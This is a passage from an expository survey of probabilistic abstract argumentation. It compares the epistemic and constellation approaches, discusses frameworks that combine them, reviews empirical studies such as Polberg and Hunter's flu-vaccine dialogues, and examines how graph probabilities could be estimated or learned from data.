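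Polberg and colleagues don't require belief in an attack to match belief in the attacker. In their example, one witness to a robbery says the criminal escaped by car and another says by bike, and someone can be sure that the statements conflict without believing either witness. Polberg and colleagues also offer a second family of postulates that connects the two beliefs. The strictest requires the degree of belief in an attack to equal that in the attacker. They think such a connection is natural when the graph comes from a logical knowledge base. The connection doesn't suit the radio listener, who believes A2 to degree 0.9 but its attack only to degree 0.1.

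The effect of the revised postulates changes abruptly at the threshold of 0.5. An attack with a degree of 0.51 restricts the two arguments as much as a certain attack does, while one with a degree of 0.49 doesn't restrict them at all. In the earlier example, the values 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for the attack satisfy the revised rational and coherent postulates. If the probability of the attack rises to 0.55, B's acceptance probability falls to 0.45. The attack now counts as believed, so the revised coherent postulate requires the values for A and B to add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.45.

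The same threshold appears when Polberg and colleagues relate a bidistribution to Dung's semantics. They delete every attack that the person doesn't believe, which leaves a single graph, and show that certain combinations of postulates give exactly the complete labellings of that graph. By contrast, a constellation modeller who gives an attack a probability of 0.6 also keeps the graph without that attack, with a probability of 0.4.

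### Why neither approach contains the other

Polberg and colleagues also prove that neither their extended approach nor the constellation approach subsumes the other. They begin with what each can imitate.

For any belief distribution over arguments, there is a subgraph distribution whose acceptance probabilities equal the degrees of belief. The construction turns each set of arguments with positive probability into a graph with no attacks and gives that graph the same probability. Because the graph has no attacks, its grounded extension contains all its arguments. The friend who divided his belief among {T, W}, {S, W}, {T, M} and {T} becomes four possible friends, each with a different graph. The numbers for single arguments stay the same, but they mean something different. The model now implies that he has probably never heard of the strike, even though he mentioned it.

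A distribution over attacks can reproduce any distribution over spanning subgraphs, because spanning subgraphs differ only in their attacks. The arguments in a full subgraph determine its attacks, so a distribution over arguments can reproduce any distribution over full subgraphs.

The copying fails when arguments and attacks vary together. In their counterexample, A and B attack each other and C attacks B. The possible graphs are:

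| Arguments | Attacks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A → B, B → A, C → B | 0.3 |
| A, B, C | A → B, B → A | 0.5 |
| A, B | A → B | 0.2 |

Neither distribution in a bidistribution can represent this alone. Nor can the pair, because it doesn't record which arguments go with which attacks. For example, the first graph can keep its probability of 0.3 while the other 0.7 is redistributed: 0.3 to A, B and C with A and B attacking each other, 0.2 to A and B alone with the same two attacks, and 0.2 to A, B and C where the only attack is A's on B. The probability of each set of arguments and each set of attacks is the same as before, but the probability that the opponent accepts both A and C under grounded semantics rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

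This failure comes from using two separate distributions. A single distribution over sets that can contain both arguments and attacks could reproduce any subgraph distribution by assigning each subgraph's probability to the set of its arguments and attacks. Polberg and colleagues chose two functions to study how the beliefs interact.

The other half of the result relies on the fact that a graph can contain an attack only if it contains the attacker, so an attack can never be more probable than its attacker. Degrees of belief have no such limit. Someone can be certain that A attacks B and still give A a degree of belief of 0, like a person who is sure that two witnesses contradict each other and thinks that one of them is lying. No probability distribution over subgraphs can represent this, because it would have to make the attack certain and A's presence impossible.

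This last step compares belief in A with the probability that A is *present*, whereas the earlier imitation compared it with the probability that the opponent *accepts* A. If we use acceptance throughout, their own graph is no longer a counterexample. If the second row of the table has all the probability, A's attack on B is certain, and A's acceptance probability is 0 because A and B are deadlocked.

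A different example supports the same conclusion. Nothing attacks A3 in the radio debate. If the listener is certain to see A3's attack on A1, she is also certain to know A3, so she accepts it in every subgraph with positive probability. But she disbelieves it. The constellation approach can represent her disbelief only if the modeller adds another placeholder argument like h to the graph.

### Strength and presence

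Prakken distinguishes the approaches by where the uncertainty lies. He associates the epistemic approach with *intrinsic* probability, which measures the strength of an argument given doubts about its premises or reasoning. He associates the constellation approach with *extrinsic* probability, which measures how likely it is that some agent has the argument at all.

He objects that the meaning of a probability is unclear when it is assigned to an argument whose structure is hidden. Probability theory assigns probabilities to statements and events, and an argument is usually neither. One could use the probability that all the premises are true, as Hunter did for arguments in classical logic. But if it is certain that most Belgians speak French and that Mathieu is Belgian, the argument that he presumably speaks French would have a strength of 1, even though he may speak only Dutch.

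An argument's strength also depends on what else we know. Suppose 90% of birds can fly, 80% of penguins can't, and Tweety is a penguin. A modeller who scored each argument separately would prefer the argument that Tweety can fly, because it uses the higher percentage, but the argument that Tweety can't fly is better because it uses more specific information.

Prakken examines a proposal by Timmer and colleagues that avoids this by defining an argument's strength as the probability of its conclusion given all the evidence. In their forensic example, a psychological report supports the claim that a suspect had a motive, with strength 0.89. The motive and a DNA match together support the claim that the suspect committed the crime, with strength 0.95. The whole argument is stronger than the part about the motive because the DNA match adds evidence.

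This is reasonable, but it can break the rational postulate. If the evidence instead made a motive 40% likely and the crime 60% likely, the argument that the suspect had *no* motive would have strength 0.6. The argument for guilt, which it attacks at an intermediate step, would also have strength 0.6. Both strengths are above 0.5, yet it is consistent to think that the suspect is probably guilty and probably had no motive.

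When two arguments conflict directly over their final conclusions, their strengths under this proposal always add up to 1, so the rational and coherent postulates hold. An abstract graph uses the same arrow for a direct conflict and for an attack on an intermediate step. Prakken concludes that the postulates can't all be minimum conditions for good probabilistic reasoning, and that one has to make the structure of arguments explicit.

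A defender of the postulates can reply that this result depends on measuring an argument by its conclusion. On Hunter and Thimm's reading, belief in the argument for guilt also requires belief in the motive, so its degree can't exceed 0.4. The degree of belief in the argument against a motive is 0.6, so the two degrees sum to at most 1 and both postulates hold. Riveret and colleagues adopt the same principle for the smaller arguments inside a larger one. But the degree of belief in the argument for guilt then no longer measures how likely the suspect is to be guilty. The reply also supports part of Prakken's case, because it works only once we specify what the number measures and what steps the argument contains.

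The objection is weaker against the constellation approach. "The opponent has this argument" is either true or false, so its probability has a clear meaning even when the modeller can't see the argument's internal structure. Hidden structure still causes problems through the independence assumption, for example when several arguments share a premise.

Another reply is that, in practice, people leave premises unstated in conversation, so a modeller often can't write down the structure Prakken asks for. She can still ask her friend how far he agrees with an argument and record the answer. But she can't safely use the postulates to fill in the degrees she hasn't asked about, because she doesn't know whether an arrow stands for a direct conflict. Most researchers accept this risk. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) sorts nineteen earlier works by approach, and only six of them deal with arguments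 that have an internal structure.

### Putting both in one framework

Riveret and colleagues combine the approaches by adding a fourth label, *off*, for an argument that is absent. They then distribute probability over labellings of the whole graph. The probability that an argument is present is one minus the probability that it is off, and the degree of belief in it is the probability that it is in. The opening example then has several possible descriptions:

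| Meaning of 0.3 | In | Out | Undecided | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he may not know the argument | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| he knows it and disbelieves it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| some of each | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither approach in its basic form can represent the situation in the last row, though it is an ordinary one. There is an even chance that the friend has heard the argument, and he may not accept it even if he has.

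The framework can also represent a choice between extensions. In the main example, a scientist wants to know whether a program is running on a distant machine with a solar panel and a battery. An argument that the program is running and an argument that it isn't attack each other. A third argument, that the machine has no power, attacks the first. It requires both the solar panel and the battery to have failed, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Under grounded semantics, the status of the program is therefore undecided with probability 0.9.

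The scientist thinks that when the question is open, the program is twice as likely to be running as not. She divides the 0.9 in that ratio, giving 0.6 for running and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for not running. (The paper has 0.61 and 0.39 because it adds rounded figures.) The 0.1 comes from uncertainty about which arguments are present, while the two-to-one split comes from her beliefs about which side is right. The constellation approach, which applies one semantics to every graph, cannot represent that split.

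The metro example would benefit from the same treatment, since the probability that the friend was deadlocked between M and W was 0.42. But one of the doubts in that example was whether T attacks S, and Riveret and colleagues don't allow uncertain attacks. They build arguments from rules. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) explains that attacks in such systems usually follow from conflicts between propositions. Riveret and colleagues expect that one could label attacks too without much technical difficulty, but leave this to future work.

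Choosing which labellings to allow also involves a trade-off. If the modeller allows only complete labellings of the arguments that are present, an unattacked argument must be either in or off. That excludes the second and third rows of the table, so she can't represent the friend who rejects T for an unstated reason. If she allows every labelling, she can represent him, but the attacks no longer restrict his beliefs, and coherence isn't guaranteed.

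In *smProbLog*, Totis, Kimmig and De Raedt combine the approaches differently, using probabilistic logic programming. Such a program contains facts and rules with independent probabilities. Each way of including or omitting them gives a possible world, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. The constellation approach adds up the probabilities of its graphs in the same way. But here the probabilities represent a person's beliefs, as in the epistemic approach. Each argument has a prior degree of belief, before the influence of other arguments. An attack becomes a rule that accepting one argument causes rejection of another, with a given probability, and a support becomes a rule that accepting one argument causes acceptance of another.

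Their worked example has six arguments about sorting household rubbish in Berlin. The proposal that Berliners should become pioneers of waste separation has a prior of 0.7. The complaint that sorting is annoying attacks it with probability 0.6. After accounting for the other arguments, the complaint has a probability of 0.21, so the proposal's final probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.21 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61. The program can also calculate how beliefs change. If the person turns out to accept the complaint, the probability of the proposal falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

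The radio listener fits this model well. If A1 has a prior of 0.9 and her other numbers stay the same, her belief in A1 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67. A2 has little effect because she doubts its relevance. A3 has little effect because she disbelieves it, which the model allows even if no argument attacks A3.

If two arguments attack each other and a possible world allows either outcome, Totis and colleagues divide that world's probability equally between the outcomes. A modeller who knows that her friend prefers walking would have to add this preference to the program, whereas with labellings she could choose a different split. The program also has no equivalent of the label off. An argument with a prior of 0.3 is true in 30% of the worlds and false in the rest. If it is false, the friend may disbelieve it or may never have heard it. To separate these cases, the modeller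 would have to add one fact for whether he knows the argument and another for whether he believes it once he does.

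## What happened when people were asked how statements relate?

Polberg and Hunter tested both approaches on people with no training in argumentation. They wrote two dialogues about flu vaccines, using information from American and British health-service websites. Online participants then went through a dialogue one step at a time. In shortened form, Dialogue 1 runs:

| Step | Speaker | Statement |
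|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | A: Hospital staff don't need flu shots. |
| 1 | P2 | B: Staff meet the virus a lot, so a shot would help them stay healthy. |
| 2 | P1 | C: Flu only travels through the air, so a mask is enough. |
| 3 | P2 | D: Flu also spreads by touch, so a mask isn't enough. |
| 4 | P1 | E: The vaccine works by giving people flu, which makes healthy people ill. |
| 5 | P2 | F: The vaccine doesn't cause flu, only side effects that people mistake for it. |

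Polberg and Hunter's *intended graph* contains the minimum they expected people to notice. By the last step it has five attacks: B on A, C on B, D on C, E on B and F on E. Dialogue 2 has eight statements about whether the vaccine is safe for children, and most of the dialogue concerns whether it contains mercury.

At every step, participants rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "don't know". They explained each rating and were asked to give any reason to disagree that the dialogue hadn't mentioned. They then compared pairs of statements, judging whether the later one was a good or somewhat good reason for or against the earlier one, related to it in a way they couldn't specify, or unrelated. At the end they said which statements they had come across before.

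Polberg and Hunter recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They screened out careless or confused participants with a language exercise, two attention checks and a comprehension test. They kept 80 of the 156 entries, 40 for each dialogue. Eleven people completed both dialogues, so the 80 entries came from 69 people.

### Who saw the intended attacks

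No more than half of the 40 participants marked all the intended attacks at any step of Dialogue 1. The highest count was 20, at the second step, and the lowest was 12 (30%), at the last. Only 7 people marked them all at every step, and only 12 did if "can't say how" is accepted in place of an attack. This was a generous test, because participants could add as many other links as they liked and still pass. With 40 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the exact figures matter less than how far they fall below 100%.

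Most participants saw that the statements were connected but disagreed about how. The table gives the percentage of each type of answer for the five intended attacks and for the link from F to A.

| Link | Attack | Support | Can't say how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 60.5 | 31.5 | 8 | 0 |
| C → B | 68.8 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| D → C | 66.7 | 25 | 8.3 | 0 |
| E → B | 53.8 | 16.3 | 21.3 | 8.8 |
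| F → E | 52.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 5 |
| F → A | 27.5 | 30 | 40 | 2.5 |

People answered again at each step, so the row for B and A contains 200 answers and the rows for F contain 40.

B recommends the shots and A says that staff don't need them, yet participants said that B supports A in nearly a third of their answers. At the first step, 18 people chose attack, 18 chose support and 4 couldn't say. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the task, and support answers did become less common later. But without the first step, 45 of the remaining 160 answers (28%) were "support". Some participants probably misunderstood the question throughout, despite the screening. A modeller who treated all these answers as people's real graphs would be modelling questionnaire mistakes as well as differences of opinion.

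The split over F and A is easier to understand. F rebuts E, E is an objection to B, and B is an objection to A. F therefore counts against A only through a chain of three attacks, and someone who hasn't traced the chain could reasonably answer "can't say how".

In Dialogue 2, people more clearly understood the words but still drew different arrows. One speaker says that only stabilisers and traces of antibiotics accompany the virus in the vaccine. The other replies that the vaccine contains thimerosal, a preservative made with mercury. Polberg and Hunter intended this as an attack, but some participants thought of a preservative as a kind of stabiliser, so they took the reply as an example of what the first speaker had said. Polberg and Hunter concede that this reading is partly justified. The dialogue ends with the statement that children get a nasal spray, from which manufacturers removed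 thimerosal over 15 years ago. Some people took this as an admission that the substance had been dangerous. Of the 40 participants, 45% said that the statement counted against the claim that the vaccine is unsafe for children, 25% said that it supported the claim, and 27.5% couldn't say.

The answers also conflict with the independence assumption. At the last step, 30% of participants marked all five intended attacks. If people recognised each attack independently, only about 8% would have done so, which is the product of the percentages for the five attacks. The comparison is rough, because four of the five percentages combine several steps, but the gap is large. People who saw one intended attack were more likely to see the others, perhaps because they had understood the task or were reading more carefully. A modeller who multiplied separate probabilities would therefore underestimate how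 many people have the whole intended graph.

Polberg and Hunter measured how much people differed by the distance between their graphs. By the last step of Dialogue 1 there were 15 pairs to classify, and each could add at most 2 to the distance, so the maximum distance was 30. The average was 13.4. Two people choosing at random among the six answers would be 17.5 apart on average, so the participants were closer to random answering than to agreement. As the dialogues went on, more people left at least one link unclassified, eventually in up to 70% of the graphs.

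Polberg and Hunter report separate results for a *core sample* of people who recognised the intended attacks in at least four of the five steps, again counting "can't say how" as recognition. It contains 16 people for Dialogue 1 and 15 for Dialogue 2. In this group, 85% of answers classed B as attacking A, and only 1.25% classed it as supporting A. This agreement is largely a product of the selection, which excluded anyone who often answered "support" for an intended attack. The core sample is more informative about links that were not used to select it. For example, 98% of its answers classed D as supporting B, compared with 84% in the full sample.

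### Reasons or sides?

Participants drew many more links than Polberg and Hunter had intended. Some of the extra links follow from the intended attacks. For example, D attacks C and C attacks B, so D defends B, and most participants said that D supports B. Adding links of this kind to the intended attacks reproduces the most common graphs in the first three steps of Dialogue 1, except for the half of the first step's answers in which B supports A.

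The answers about later steps are harder to explain. In the intended graph E doesn't defend C against anything, but people answered that E supports C 44% of the time and that it attacks C only 29% of the time. Both statements give reasons for staff not to have the shot. Polberg and Hunter conclude that people see positive links that defence can't account for, and that a model of dialogue therefore needs support links as well as attacks. They can reproduce more of the links by deriving extra attacks from supports, as theories of bipolar graphs do, but they have to repeat the procedure or add further links by hand.

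Their tables also fit a much simpler rule, which is that two statements by the same speaker support each other and two by different speakers conflict. The rule predicts the most common answer for 41 of the 43 pairs in the two dialogues. The exceptions are the links from F to A and from F to C, where the most common answer was "can't say how". In the core sample, the rule is right for all 43.

Participants may therefore have been reporting which side each statement was on. That would weaken the case for any particular theory of indirect attacks, because a person can see that two statements belong to the same side without treating one as a reason to believe the other. The study can't separate the two explanations, since the speakers took turns throughout and always argued opposite sides. Polberg and Hunter suggest a follow-up that would help, in which people see the arguments in random order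 and outside a dialogue.

### How far people agreed

To compare the ratings with the epistemic approach, Polberg and Hunter converted them into equally spaced degrees of belief. "Strongly disagree" became 0, "disagree" became 1/6, and so on up to 1 for "strongly agree". "Don't know" became 1/2, the same as "neither agree nor disagree".

In both dialogues, most people used at least four different levels. Polberg and Hunter take this as evidence that three labels are too few to describe what people think. They show that the pattern of levels differs from what random clicking would produce, so people chose their answers deliberately. But the questionnaire offered seven levels, and respondents may have made fine distinctions because the options were there. The evidence would be stronger if the distinctions were stable, or if they predicted something that three labels couldn't.

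For each postulate, Polberg and Hunter calculated the share of steps at which a participant's ratings satisfied it, then averaged over participants. The postulates about an attacker and its target had high averages, particularly the preferential, rational, strict and protective ones in Dialogue 1. Some of the people who broke the rational postulate had good explanations. One agreed with both A and B, explaining that staff shouldn't have to get a shot but that those who chose to would benefit. This person had read A as a claim about compulsion, and B is hardly an objection to that claim.

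But these postulates are fairly easy to satisfy. A person who picked among the seven levels at random would satisfy the rational postulate at about 63% of the steps of Dialogue 1, judged against the intended graph. Polberg and Hunter describe their result as similar to the 78% another study found for the corresponding condition, which is better than chance, but by less than the figure alone suggests. Neutral answers make the rational postulate even easier to satisfy. Dialogue 2 was more technical, and more of its participants neither believed nor disbelieved the statements. They satisfied the rational postulate more often, but satisfied the strict and protective postulates, which require taking a position, less often.

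The coherent postulate did much worse, but this result depends on how answers are converted to numbers. Suppose someone agrees with an attacker and somewhat disagrees with its target. The degrees are 5/6 and 2/6, which add up to more than 1 and so break the postulate. If "somewhat disagree" had meant 0.15, the same answers would have satisfied it. The rational, strict and protective postulates are less sensitive to the conversion because they depend only on which side of neutral each answer falls.

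The strength people gave a link was also only loosely connected to their belief in its source. In Dialogue 1, people mostly gave "good reason" links to statements they felt strongly about and "somewhat good reason" links to statements they felt weakly about. The pattern was weaker in Dialogue 2, where weakly held statements had about as many strong links as moderate ones. Strong feeling here includes strong disagreement, so a participant could firmly reject a statement and still call it a good reason for or against another. This fits the extension of the epistemic approach in which attacks have their own degrees of belief.

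### Reasons people kept to themselves

People's ratings fit the postulates that require reasons for belief or disbelief much less well than those about attackers and targets, and the results for the former depended more on which graph was used. Polberg and Hunter first evaluated the ratings against the attacks each person had marked, then added the reasons from that person's written explanations and evaluated them again. In Dialogue 1, adding these reasons made a significant difference for the discharging and trusting postulates and almost none for the rational one. Some people who seemed to lack a reason therefore had one that was missing from the modeller's graph.

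Some beliefs remained unexplained even though participants were asked to write down their reasons and expected to do so. In Dialogue 1, eight people gave answers such as "this is true" or "I disagree" about statements that were new to them, before the dialogue had given them any basis for a judgement. Five people did so in Dialogue 2. Polberg and Hunter think that these participants couldn't or didn't want to say more. The study doesn't show which, but the difference matters to a modeller because someone who is hiding a reason might reveal it in a more trusting conversation, while someone who has only a feeling has nothing to reveal.

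Undisclosed knowledge may also explain why opinions barely moved. On the intended graph, grounded semantics changes its verdict at every step of Dialogue 1:

| Step | New statement | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | out | in |
| 2 | C | in | out |
| 3 | D | out | in |
| 4 | E | in | out |
| 5 | F | out | in |

Nobody followed this pattern for B. The same 90% of participants agreed with B at every step, and the other 10% always disagreed. For A, 75% always disagreed, 17.5% always agreed, and the remaining three people changed their position. In Dialogue 2, 17.5% changed between agreement, disagreement and neutrality about B, and 10% did so about A.

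They may still have reasoned well, since C and E are false, and anyone who already knew that flu spreads by touch had an answer to C before D appeared. But some people relied on false beliefs of their own, such as that flu shots cause flu. In Dialogue 2, most of those who changed their minds moved towards the speaker who was wrong, and the later correction often failed to reverse this.

The dialogue did affect how strongly people agreed. Ratings of B in Dialogue 1 changed significantly between every pair of neighbouring steps, alternating in direction, as one would expect if each attack on B lowered people's agreement slightly and each reply restored it. With only three labels, none of these changes would have been visible, so they are better evidence for degrees of belief than the number of levels people used. Still, Polberg and Hunter warn that some of the changes may be noise. The average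 change per statement in Dialogue 1 was less than one point on the scale.

### From a group to one opponent

Polberg and Hunter note that the shares of participants who drew each graph form a subgraph distribution, and they see the variety of graphs as support for the constellation approach. The variety does show that a modeller can't assume everyone has the same graph as her, but it doesn't show how uncertain she should be about a particular person. If 60% of people see an attack, 0.6 is a sensible probability for a stranger from the same population, but it may be far too low or too high for someone she knows well. To test the approach as a model of an opponent, researchers would have to give modellers some information about a person, ask them for probabilities, and compare these with the graph that the person draws. Polberg and Hunter didn't attempt this. They also didn't test whether the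 constellation calculation predicts which statements people accept, since they never applied a semantics to the participants' graphs in that way.

The researchers call the study exploratory and its results indicative. It covers one topic, on which many people already had firm opinions. The researchers suspect that the relation task was more confusing than they had expected and that some participants were tired by the end.

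### Does a defended argument recover?

Other experiments tested the narrower question of whether belief in A recovers when B attacks A and C then attacks B. In formal semantics, this recovery is called *reinstatement*. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested it on 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of their examples, argument A is that the battery in Alex's car is dead, so the car will halt. Argument B is that the battery was changed today, so it works. Argument C is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

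Average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 when people saw A alone. It fell to 4.0 when they also saw B, and rose to 5.2 when they saw C. The reply reversed about two thirds of the drop caused by the objection. People's confidence changed much more than in the flu-vaccine study, probably because they had no prior opinions about Alex's car.

Under both grounded and preferred semantics, A should recover fully. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection reminds people of others, so their private beliefs affect their answers. But their check on the materials suggests a simpler explanation. They asked 18 other people to rate the conclusions of the attacking arguments, and the average was 5.1 without the reply and 4.1 with it, where 4 means "as false as true". On average, C left people undecided about B, and someone who is undecided about an objection has no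 reason to return to full confidence in its target.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment with more people in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. In their first version, the 103 participants who gave complete answers rated A 5.61 on average when it was alone and 5.21 after the reply, so the incomplete recovery is a stable result. They then tried to remove it. In a second version, people saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them, but the final rating was much the same, at 5.12. In a third, people first read general rules, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. This raised confidence both before the attack and after the reply, but the gap between the two remained. Neither result supports the explanation that people's private beliefs affect their ratings.

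Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues offer another explanation, which is close to the constellation approach. The participants may not have had the experimenters' graph in mind. A contains the premise that the battery is dead, which contradicts B's conclusion that it works, so some people could see A and B as attacking each other. If they also see B and C as attacking each other, grounded semantics no longer accepts A. They report that Cramer and Guillaume's earlier experiment, *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, found that some people do read such attacks as mutual. The average of 5.2 could then combine participants who recovered their confidence completely with others whose graph gave them no reason to.

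They also doubt that such findings can settle which semantics is correct. People are bad at reasoning about probabilities, but nobody thinks this refutes probability theory. This caution applies when a semantics is meant as a standard for good reasoning. But a modeller who wants to predict what her opponent will accept needs to know how he reasons, even if he reasons badly.

### When everyone has the same graph

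Grounded and preferred semantics give different results when C and D attack each other and both attack B, which attacks A. The grounded extension is empty, while every preferred extension contains A. In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues found that acceptance of A recovered as well in this case as with a single defender. In one example, B includes the claim that Cody is a bird, C that he is a rabbit, and D that he is a cat. He isn't a bird whether C or D is right, and the participants seem to have reasoned this way, which favours preferred semantics.

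Later evidence suggests the opposite. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in a technical report on human evaluation of complex argumentation frameworks, tested 61 students on twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each. The students imagined themselves on an island where the inhabitants gave conflicting information about buried treasure. In every attack, one islander said that another wasn't trustworthy. The students saw the arguments in words and as a graph, answered alone, discussed the problem in small groups, and then gave a final judgement of accept, reject or undecided.

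Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of these judgements, preferred semantics 68.4%, and a rule called CF2 75.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. CF2 divides a graph into groups of arguments that attack each other in circles, and chooses the largest possible conflict-free sets within each group. Cramer and Guillaume found that some students used a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicts very well, while others used a more demanding one that mostly fits CF2. *SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) then proposed a new semantics, partly to fit such judgements better.

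These students agreed with the formal rules much more than the flu-vaccine participants did, probably because of how the studies were designed. Cramer and Guillaume showed people the graph, invented a topic nobody knew anything about, and told them to trust every islander unless they had a good reason not to. They also chose a type of attack that people tend to see as going only one way. Each of these choices removed a source of disagreement that Polberg and Hunter had left in. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

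The comparison is moderately encouraging for the constellation approach. When people have the same graph, a standard semantics predicts about three quarters of their judgements. The approach doesn't account for the remaining quarter, because it assumes that everybody with a given graph accepts the same arguments. If some people follow grounded semantics and others CF2, a modeller also needs to assign a probability to each semantics her opponent might use.

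### Texts, chats and counted worlds

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren gave each participant a short text on one of four subjects. In one, a politician says that a region will be poorer if it becomes independent, and a financial expert presents a document that contradicts this. A longer version adds that more recent research disputes the document. According to Polberg and Hunter, most people who read the short version sided with the expert, and most who read the longer one couldn't decide. This matched the formal theory behind the experiment, although a simple chain in which each argument attacks the one before it would have made the politician's claim acceptable again. Personal knowledge again influenced the answers. Some readers refused to believe the better-supported weather forecast because they considered all forecasts unreliable.

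Rosenfeld and Kraus studied what people choose to say. In one experiment, participants read two sides of a discussion and picked which of four arguments they would use next. In others, the researchers analysed real conversations and had people chat with a program about flu vaccination, using arguments from a fixed list. Polberg and Hunter report that the choices often didn't fit grounded, preferred or stable semantics, though 78% were conflict-free. They object that Rosenfeld and Kraus drew the graphs themselves, as do Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues. In one example, the reply to "we should buy an SUV" is that it's too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus count this as a one-way attack, but a participant could easily think that the two statements attack each other. A poor fit may therefore mean that the semantics doesn't describe how people reason, or that the graph doesn't match how participants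 see the arguments. What a person says next also depends on politeness and strategy, so it is an indirect measure of what they accept.

Experiments of this kind have continued. Cerutti, Cramer, Hunter, Polberg and others wrote a 2021 handbook chapter, *Empirical cognitive studies about formal argumentation*, and Guillaume, Cramer and van der Torre (2022) published a study, *Reasoning on conflicting information*. But as of 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the flu-vaccine study on another topic, so its figures for how often people draw different graphs still come from two dialogues.

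One experiment comes close to testing the arithmetic that the constellation approach uses. In *Enumerating preferred extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren asked 420 people how likely they were to believe a conclusion that held in some of several possible worlds, which were the preferred extensions of a hidden graph. For example, "Joe is a Republican" might hold in two worlds out of six. People's ratings rose with the share of worlds in which the conclusion held, but the correlation was only 0.288. When the same proportions appeared as ordinary probabilities, such as two messages out of six, the correlation was 0.280. So people weren't noticeably worse at judging extensions than at judging plain frequencies, and in both cases the proportion explained little of the variation in their answers. The experiment gave participants the extensions ready-made. In a real conversation, a person would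 first have to work out which arguments can be accepted together, and the flu-vaccine answers suggest that people disagree even earlier, about which statements conflict.

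## Where can the probabilities come from?

The calculations so far used probabilities that somebody simply chose, such as the 0.6 chance that the friend takes T to attack S. We can estimate the probability of a single attack from the share of survey respondents who see it, at least when the opponent is a stranger. Estimating the probability of a whole graph this way is much harder.

By the end of Dialogue 1 in Polberg and Hunter's flu-vaccine survey, participants had to classify 15 pairs of statements, choosing from four types of answer for each. That makes 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible graphs, but only 40 people answered. Dialogue 2 had eight statements and 28 pairs, which makes about 7 × 10¹⁶ graphs.

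If the modeller uses the shares directly, at most 40 graphs get a positive probability. A graph that one person drew gets 0.025, and a graph that differs from it in a single link may get zero. A common way to avoid zeros is to add one imaginary respondent to every category. Here that would add 1.07 billion imaginary respondents to 40 real ones, and the graphs that people drew would together get less than a ten-millionth of the probability.

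Some probabilities can be estimated from far less data. To estimate how likely a stranger is to accept B, the modeller can check whether B is accepted in each of the 40 graphs and take the share in which it is. Because this is a single proportion, 40 people are enough to estimate it to within about 15 percentage points, however many graphs are possible. She has less data to work with once she knows something about her opponent and counts only the respondents who match him. If half of the 40 gave the same answer as he did to one question, half of those also agreed with him on a second, and half of those on a third, only five are left.

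She can also estimate each link separately. This takes 45 numbers for six statements, three for each pair, each estimated from all 40 respondents. But it assumes that a person's answers are independent, and in the survey they were not. Allowing for a correlation between every two pairs would raise the total to 990 numbers, more than the 600 answers available. A compromise with fewer numbers is to assume two types of respondent, say careful and confused readers, with independent answers within each type. That takes 91 numbers, and it could explain why people who saw one attack tended to see the others.

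### Combining opinions about the graph

Data often consist of opinions about parts of a graph. Hunter and Noor (2020), in *Aggregation of Perspectives Using the Constellations Approach to Probabilistic Argumentation*, define a language for these opinions, which they call perspectives. They set out general properties for combining perspectives and some specific methods for finding the subgraph distribution that best reflects them. They suggest using the approach to summarise online reviews and to combine conflicting reports.

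A small invented case shows one choice that any such method has to make. Four people review a phone, and all of them say that its poor battery counts against buying it. Two add that a software update has fixed the battery. One says that the update didn't help, and one doesn't mention it. The argument for buying the phone is accepted if the update defeats the complaint about the battery, so the result depends on how one treats the silent review:

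| Treatment of the silent review | Acceptance probability of buying |
|---|---|
| the reviewer sees no attack on the complaint | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| both views are equally likely | 2.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.63 |
| the odds are the same as among the other three | 2.67 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.67 |

The first treatment makes sense if reviewers mention everything they consider relevant. The third makes sense if they leave things out at random.

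Reviews and reports also need different calculations, so a method that only averages opinions can't be right for both. Each reviewer describes their own graph, so the share who see an attack is a natural estimate of how common that view is. But if three acquaintances tell the modeller whether her friend sees T as an attack on S, they are all describing one graph, and some of them may be wrong. If all three say yes, the share is 1. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the modeller started with even odds, the probability that her friend sees the attack is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93. With thirty such acquaintances, of whom twenty say yes and ten say no, the share is 0.67 but the probability is above 0.999.

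### Learning attacks from verdicts

People may reveal which arguments they accept without saying which ones conflict. A reviewer who complains about the battery but still gives the phone five stars presumably doesn't think the complaint defeats the case for buying it. Riveret and Governatori (2016), in *On Learning Attacks in Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation*, try to reconstruct the hidden attacks from such verdicts. They assume that an observer repeatedly sees which arguments are present and whether each is in, out or undecided under grounded semantics.

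Their algorithm starts with every possible attack, including each argument's attack on itself, and gives each a credit of 0. Every observation then changes the credits:

| Observed labels | Change in credit |
|---|---|
| both arguments in | lower the attacks between them |
| one in, the other undecided | lower the attacks between them |
| both undecided, and every other possible attacker of either is out or absent | raise the attacks between them |
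| one in, the other out, and no other possible attacker of the second is in | raise the attack from the first to the second, lower the reverse |

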